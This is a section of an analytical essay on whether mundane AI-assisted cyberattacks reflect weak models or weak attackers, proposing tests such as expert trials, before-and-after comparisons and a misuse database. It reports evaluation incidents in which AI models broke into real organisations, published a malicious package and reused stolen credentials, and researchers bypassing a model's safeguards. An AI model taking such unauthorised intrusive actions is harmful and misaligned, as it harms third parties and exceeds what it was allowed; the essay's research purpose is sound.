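The mundane cases of 2024 and 2025 may have come from weak models or from weak actors. To tell which, we need evidence that we would expect to differ between the two explanations. If the models were weak, an expert would have got little more from them than the people the companies caught, but if the actors were weak, an expert would have done much better with the same models. Even a full breakdown of Anthropic's banned accounts wouldn't show which explanation is right.

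Models improve quickly, so an impressive result from late 2026 doesn't prove that the models available in 2024 were already capable and that attackers used them poorly. Safeguards can also make a strong model look weak, so a test has to distinguish between what a model can do and what an attacker can get it to do.

| Evidence | If the models are weak | If the models are strong and the recorded actors are weak |
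|---|---|---|
| Models tested without a malicious user | They fail against real systems | They get in with little human help |
| One group before and after it took up AI | Even a skilled group works at its old pace | A skilled group speeds up or builds better tools, and a weak one changes little |
| Withdrawal of a model | Attacks continue as before | Attacks by the model's skilled users fall |
| Victims, responders and leaked chats | Skilled attackers try AI and drop it | Skilled attackers rely on AI and do more than the recorded cases suggest |
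| Trials with novices and experts | Neither group gains much | Experts gain much more than novices |
| Database linking AI misuse to attacks | Attackers who take up AI do no more harm than similar attackers who don't | Skilled attackers who take up AI do more harm than similar ones who don't |

### Tests with no malicious user

In 2026 several AI companies accidentally tested their models on real targets. Irregular, which builds security tests for AI developers, ran capture-the-flag exercises on practice systems that should have been disconnected from the internet. A misconfiguration left them connected, and some of the models broke into real organisations.

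Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such cases. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it attacked the real one in four separate runs and got into a database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

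Other companies had similar accidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Meta confirmed its own incident to Osmonbekov (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's case was technically more impressive. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

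In Anthropic's tests, nobody told the models how to attack. The prompts gave a scenario, a target and a secret to find, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A model that needed a skilled person to direct it would have failed, so these incidents are strong evidence against the weak-models explanation for any mundane case that involved a comparable model without safeguards.

They reveal much less about the models of 2024 and early 2025. The tests that OpenAI cited in February 2024 and the Cisco researchers' later test mostly favour the weak-models explanation, but the same models might have done better with modern agent software. Researchers could check this cheaply by giving the old models that software, removing the safeguards and having experts direct them. If the old models still failed, the weak-models explanation would look right for that period. If they succeeded, attackers at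 the time did not know how to use the models' full capabilities.

The accidental break-ins can also make models look more capable than they are, because the companies searched for successes. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. Most of those runs never involved a real target, so six in 141,006 isn't a success rate. To calculate one, Anthropic would have to count the runs in which a model tried to enter a real system and failed.

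The targets were also easy. Anthropic wrote that Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not use complex flaws. A model that can find one poorly protected company among 9,000 is much more useful to a criminal who will rob anyone than to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

An attacker would also face safeguards that these tests left out. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The tests measure what the models can do without those safeguards, and an attacker using the released version might get far less help.

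Training also limits what models will do, though an attacker may be able to persuade them to go further. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, which is close to GTG-1002's cover story that it was testing clients' defences. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Whether a model attacks may therefore depend partly on the user's skill at lying.

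#### Expert-directed research on software flaws

Experts who use a model to look for software flaws can get closer to the limits of its abilities than a chatbot user would. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than "all but the most skilled human security experts". If that is right, the weak-models explanation does not hold for Mythos 5. But when an expert and a model find a flaw together, nobody can tell how much the model added unless other experts search the same software without AI.

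Comparing models can show whether a stronger model helped someone more than a weaker one would have. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code to demonstrate how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. On these tasks, the researchers could therefore have got the same help from a weaker model. The comparison doesn't show how they would have done without any AI.

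Anthropic has since proposed a scale for such bypasses that partly separates the model's contribution from the user's skill. It would separately score how far a bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models, and how much skilled prompting and effort an attack would still require. If companies also scored their misuse cases this way, readers could see in which cases the model had helped an unskilled user.

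### One group before and after it took up AI

Security firms have tracked some hacking groups for years, so they can compare how a group worked before and after it started using AI. This is Holland's first solution to the problem that no one can observe how the group would have worked without AI over the same period. It works only if nothing else about the group changed.

GTG-20006 is the best candidate for telling the two explanations apart, because it has a suspected link to Midnight Blizzard, which has a long history. Its AI agents rebuild malware that security products have detected, a job that espionage groups used to do themselves.

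An analyst could measure this by counting the days between the first detection of a tool and the first appearance of its replacement. Security firms could calculate the delay before the group used AI from dated samples of its malware, and analysts could use Anthropic's logs to help estimate the delay afterward. Anthropic describes the old way of working only as a general pattern among espionage groups, so the comparison would need figures for this group.

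The analysis would also need a comparison group that doesn't use AI, because tools and methods change for everyone. Suppose that before adopting AI, a group takes 30 days to replace a detected tool, and afterwards it takes 5. Over the same period, a similar group without AI goes from 30 days to 20, perhaps because better free tools have appeared. The first group improved by 25 days and the second by 10, so the estimated effect of AI is 15 days. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. To test whether skill matters, the analyst would repeat the comparison for weaker groups. If AI saved them only a day or two, that would support the weak-actors explanation.

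Individual jobs can also provide a baseline. GTG-20006 stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the product's design, components and suppliers. If engineers did the same job on a similar product without AI, the difference in time would be a rough estimate of the hours AI saved the group.

Groups that change dramatically after they start using AI are more likely to appear in a public report than groups that try it and gain nothing, so the published cases may make its effect look larger than it is. If most skilled groups now use AI, analysts will also struggle to find any that don't.

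The analyst also has to be sure that the "before" and "after" groups are the same people. Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard. If that link is wrong, the analyst would be comparing two different groups. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates pose a milder form of the same problem, because they use their own tools and methods.

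### Withdrawing a model

If skilled attackers depend on a model, their attacks should slow down when it becomes unavailable. Unlike the misuse record, this test would also cover attackers the company has never noticed, because they would lose access too.

A withdrawal of this kind happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile users could bypass the safeguards. In late June the government let more than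 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

In some respects this was a good natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes who has access to something. The order took effect immediately, so attackers couldn't prepare for it. The government was also responding to Amazon's findings about the safeguards rather than to a wave of attacks, which might have died down without the order.

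But the withdrawal almost certainly can't tell the two explanations apart, because attackers had hardly used the withdrawn models. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for a criminal group to build its operations around it. The hackers Anthropic described in September were all using its other models, which remained available. We would therefore expect no visible change in attacks in June under either explanation.

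National crime figures are also too noisy to show a small effect. Japanese companies reported 185 breaches through unauthorised access in June 2026, or about 117 per 19 days, the length of Fable 5's absence. Chance alone could easily move that number by 21 in either direction, or 18%, even if reports arrived independently. An attack that happened in June may not be discovered until July. If Fable 5 had been behind 5% of the attacks, its absence wouldn't have shown up in the count.

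If attacks had changed, the cause would have been unclear, because defenders lost Mythos 5 at the same time, which could have made attacks more successful. Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, so attackers who returned on 1 July had a slightly different tool.

Cutting off a single group that relies on a model would be a more useful test. After a company bans the group, security firms could watch whether its attacks become slower or less frequent. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran further attacks for about three weeks using a stolen AI key, so investigators could compare its pace during those weeks with its pace before and after. The slowdown after a ban would probably understate the total uplift from AI, because the group can switch to another model. It would measure only how much better the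 first model was than its replacement, plus any disruption from switching.

### Victims, responders and leaked chats

Victims and the specialists who help them recover can find attackers whom no AI company has noticed. In October 2026 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission released *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"), which gives the number of reports from companies since April. Many people took the figures as evidence of an AI-driven crime wave.

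| Month in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October (first 16 days) | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by staff of the Japanese website Nippon.com, reported that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI. The regulator's figures include no information about AI use.

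The number of reports can also rise much faster than the number of attacks. A company and the contractor that handles its personal data may both report the same incident, and one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. At September's rate, the regulator would have received about 162 reports in the first 16 days of October, but it received 668 more than that. One attack that affected 668 of a provider's customers could account for the difference. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on one such provider on 13 November that affected about 2,200 companies, more than all the reports the regulator had received since April. That attack came too late to explain the October figures, but a similar earlier one could have.

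Attacks on such providers did become more common. A survey by MM Research Institute, a Japanese market research firm, found fewer than 10 a month until the summer and 52 in November. The institute suggests that attackers are singling out companies that hold a lot of personal data. If so, part of the rise may be due to attackers changing targets, although AI may have made those targets easier to attack.

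Companies may also have looked harder for breaches. They must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, but they may discover it months after the break-in. News of a wave of attacks could lead many companies to check their systems and find old intrusions. The figures are also preliminary and leave out reports made through other regulators, such as those for finance and telecommunications.

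Japan's weak defences are a less convincing explanation for the jump. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) stresses old systems and poor security, and *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) describes how exposed the country was. These weaknesses help to explain why the attacks worked, but old systems don't become five times weaker in a month, so something else must have changed in October.

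Evidence from the attackers' equipment makes AI a more likely cause. A Japanese-led investigation found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October (The Straits Times, *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*, 2026). Most hosted AI tools that search for weaknesses. The security firm TrendAI separately described an operation in which 44 AI agents automated every stage from finding targets to stealing data. The attackers had tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan (TECH+, *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化*, 2026). Together with the British warning of a marked rise since September, this evidence makes it likely that AI contributed to the increase in Japan, though nobody can yet say how much.

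A real rise would be evidence that AI is useful to attackers now, but it wouldn't show whether they are skilled. A few experts could run 1,000 servers, or hundreds of beginners could each rent one or two. The rise also wouldn't explain the older record, because either a sudden improvement in the tools or attackers finally learning to use them could have caused it.

Seized devices and leaked internal chats could answer both questions. Criminal gangs often have experts and beginners working together with the same tools. If the models were weak, the chats should show even the experts trying them and giving up. If many of the actors were unskilled, the chats should show experts getting good results while beginners struggle. Chats from 2024 and 2025 would be especially useful because they would show how attackers used the models involved in the mundane cases on record. Older leaks could supply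 a baseline. The internal chats of the ransomware gang Conti leaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so they record how such a gang divided its work and how long jobs took without AI.

Evidence from leaks and seizures is also biased. Police seize devices from people they can find and arrest, and investigators find servers that operators have failed to hide, so careless attackers may be overrepresented here too. Gang members may exaggerate their results to a boss or not mention using AI for work they claim as their own.

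Victims also miss attacks. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations that Claude had broken into during its tests. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but Claude had used basic techniques and made no attempt to hide, and a skilled attacker would be harder to spot. Anthropic also missed the fourth incident in its first search, although it had the complete transcripts.

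### Trials with novices and experts

A trial can directly measure uplift at each skill level. Researchers would recruit novices and experienced attackers, such as professional penetration testers, and randomly give AI to half of each group. In the earlier notation, this provides Y(s,1) and Y(s,0) for both values of s. Each trial so far has supplied only part of this data. RAND's trial focused on people below expert level, who mostly failed its harder tasks, and the trial with penetration testers had no novices.

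The gains below are invented, but they show how researchers could interpret the results of a trial that used models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Novices' gain | Experts' gain | What it would suggest about the mundane record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 points | The models were weak |
| 3 points | 25 points | The actors were weak |
| 25 points | 5 points | Weak actors should have gained a lot, so something else held them back |
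| 25 points | 25 points | The models were strong for everyone, so something else held the recorded actors back |

In the last two rows, neither explanation works. The recorded actors may have run into safeguards, wanted only translations and small fixes, or already had ready-made tools for their crimes. To test the first possibility, researchers could give some participants the model with its safeguards on and others the same model with them off. The difference could be large, since half of the participants with AI in RAND's trial were refused at least once. Adding a group with a current model would show whether the answer has changed since 2025.

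Such a trial needs about 500 participants, half of them experts, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) between novices' and experts' gains from AI. Detecting an average gain of that size at one skill level takes only about 125. About 125 are also enough to compare the two groups if every participant does one task with AI and a similar one without it, as in the reverse engineering study, provided that people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. But people learn from the first task, and few experts have time for two operations that each take several days.

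The choice of task matters as much as the number of people. Almost no one completed RAND's harder chains, and researchers would learn just as little about experts from a task that experts always complete without help. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. They also want researchers to agree on standard measures of uplift, which would let researchers pool experts from different trials. Scoring each stage of an attack would also help by counting partial progress.

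Professional testers differ from criminals in ways that a trial can't remove. They work with permission, so they don't have to worry about the police, and some have little practice with AI. Months of practice might let a determined gang get more out of a model than an expert does in a one-day trial. Practice networks also tend to lack defenders who fight back. Making these networks more realistic can be risky, as shown by the accidents at Irregular, which involved an unintended connection to the internet.

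### RAND's proposed database

Aguirre and colleagues also recommend that AI companies and the teams that track attackers build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. AI companies can see users' conversations but seldom learn what came of them, and the responders who see the damage seldom have access to those conversations. Linking their records would show which users went on to attack someone and how much harm they did.

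The closest existing resource is Anthropic's data on 832 banned accounts, part of which it shared with Verizon. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of those actors had misused Claude Code, so most had an agent available. Yet some methods common in real attacks, such as tampering with cloud systems, were relatively rare in the data. The attackers may have done that work without AI, used another company's model, or never reached that stage. Anthropic can't tell from its own data which of these happened, but records from victims could show it.

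The proposed database would be most useful if it included attackers who didn't use AI. To limit confounding, each entry would have to record evidence of the attacker's skill from before any AI use, so that analysts could compare similar attackers. Entries would also need the date AI use began, the model and its safeguards, any refusals, and how the case was discovered. With enough entries, analysts could make the before-and-after comparison for dozens of groups instead of one.

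Researchers can also use two overlapping lists of attackers to estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists count fish this way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose responders identify 40 skilled attackers who used a company's model, and the company had independently caught two of them. Its detection rate for skilled attackers is then about 5%. If the company has caught ten skilled attackers altogether, about 200 have used its model (10/0.05). A mundane record's strength as evidence depends heavily on this detection rate, which can't be calculated from the misuse record alone.

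With only two matches, the true detection rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. The lists also have to be independent, but AI companies often start from groups that security firms already track. The same attackers therefore tend to appear on both lists, which would make the company's detection look better than it is. Responders would also have to work out which model an attacker used, and they often can't do that from the damage alone.

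The database would also need a shared vocabulary. Guru and colleagues point out that the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue has no entries for an AI agent that chains the stages of an attack together or changes course without human instructions. Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

Companies have reasons not to take part, since a public list of cases could embarrass them, expose their customers' data or reveal their detection methods to attackers. "Widely accessible" may therefore have to mean accessible only to approved researchers. Anthropic has promised to give the US government its threat intelligence reports before publication. If other companies did the same, one agency could begin to compare their cases with reports from victims.

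### Which evidence would help most?

A trial with both novices and experts would separate the explanations best, because only a trial would measure uplift at different skill levels without relying on detected cases. Retesting old models would be much cheaper and could come first. If the old models fail even when experts use them with modern software, a trial of those models would be unnecessary.

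| Rank | Evidence | How well it would separate the explanations | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trial with novices and experts, using old and current models | Very well, if the tasks are realistic and enough experts take part | Medium, since experts are scarce and long tasks are expensive |
| 2 | Old models retested by experts without safeguards | Well for the models' limits, but with no direct evidence about the actors | High, if companies still have the models |
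| 3 | Skilled and weak groups before and after they took up AI | Fairly well, if similar groups without AI are available for comparison | Medium, since AI companies and security firms would have to combine their data |
| 4 | Database linking misuse to attacks | Fairly well, and it could also show how many skilled attackers companies miss | Low at first, since it requires rival companies to share sensitive data |
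| 5 | Leaked chats and seized devices | Fairly well for the gangs they cover | Low, since researchers can't plan for them |
| 6 | Breach counts such as Japan's | Poorly, since they show neither the attackers' skill nor whether they used AI | High, since regulators already collect them |
| 7 | The withdrawal of June 2026 | Hardly at all, since attackers had barely used the models | High, but with little to learn |
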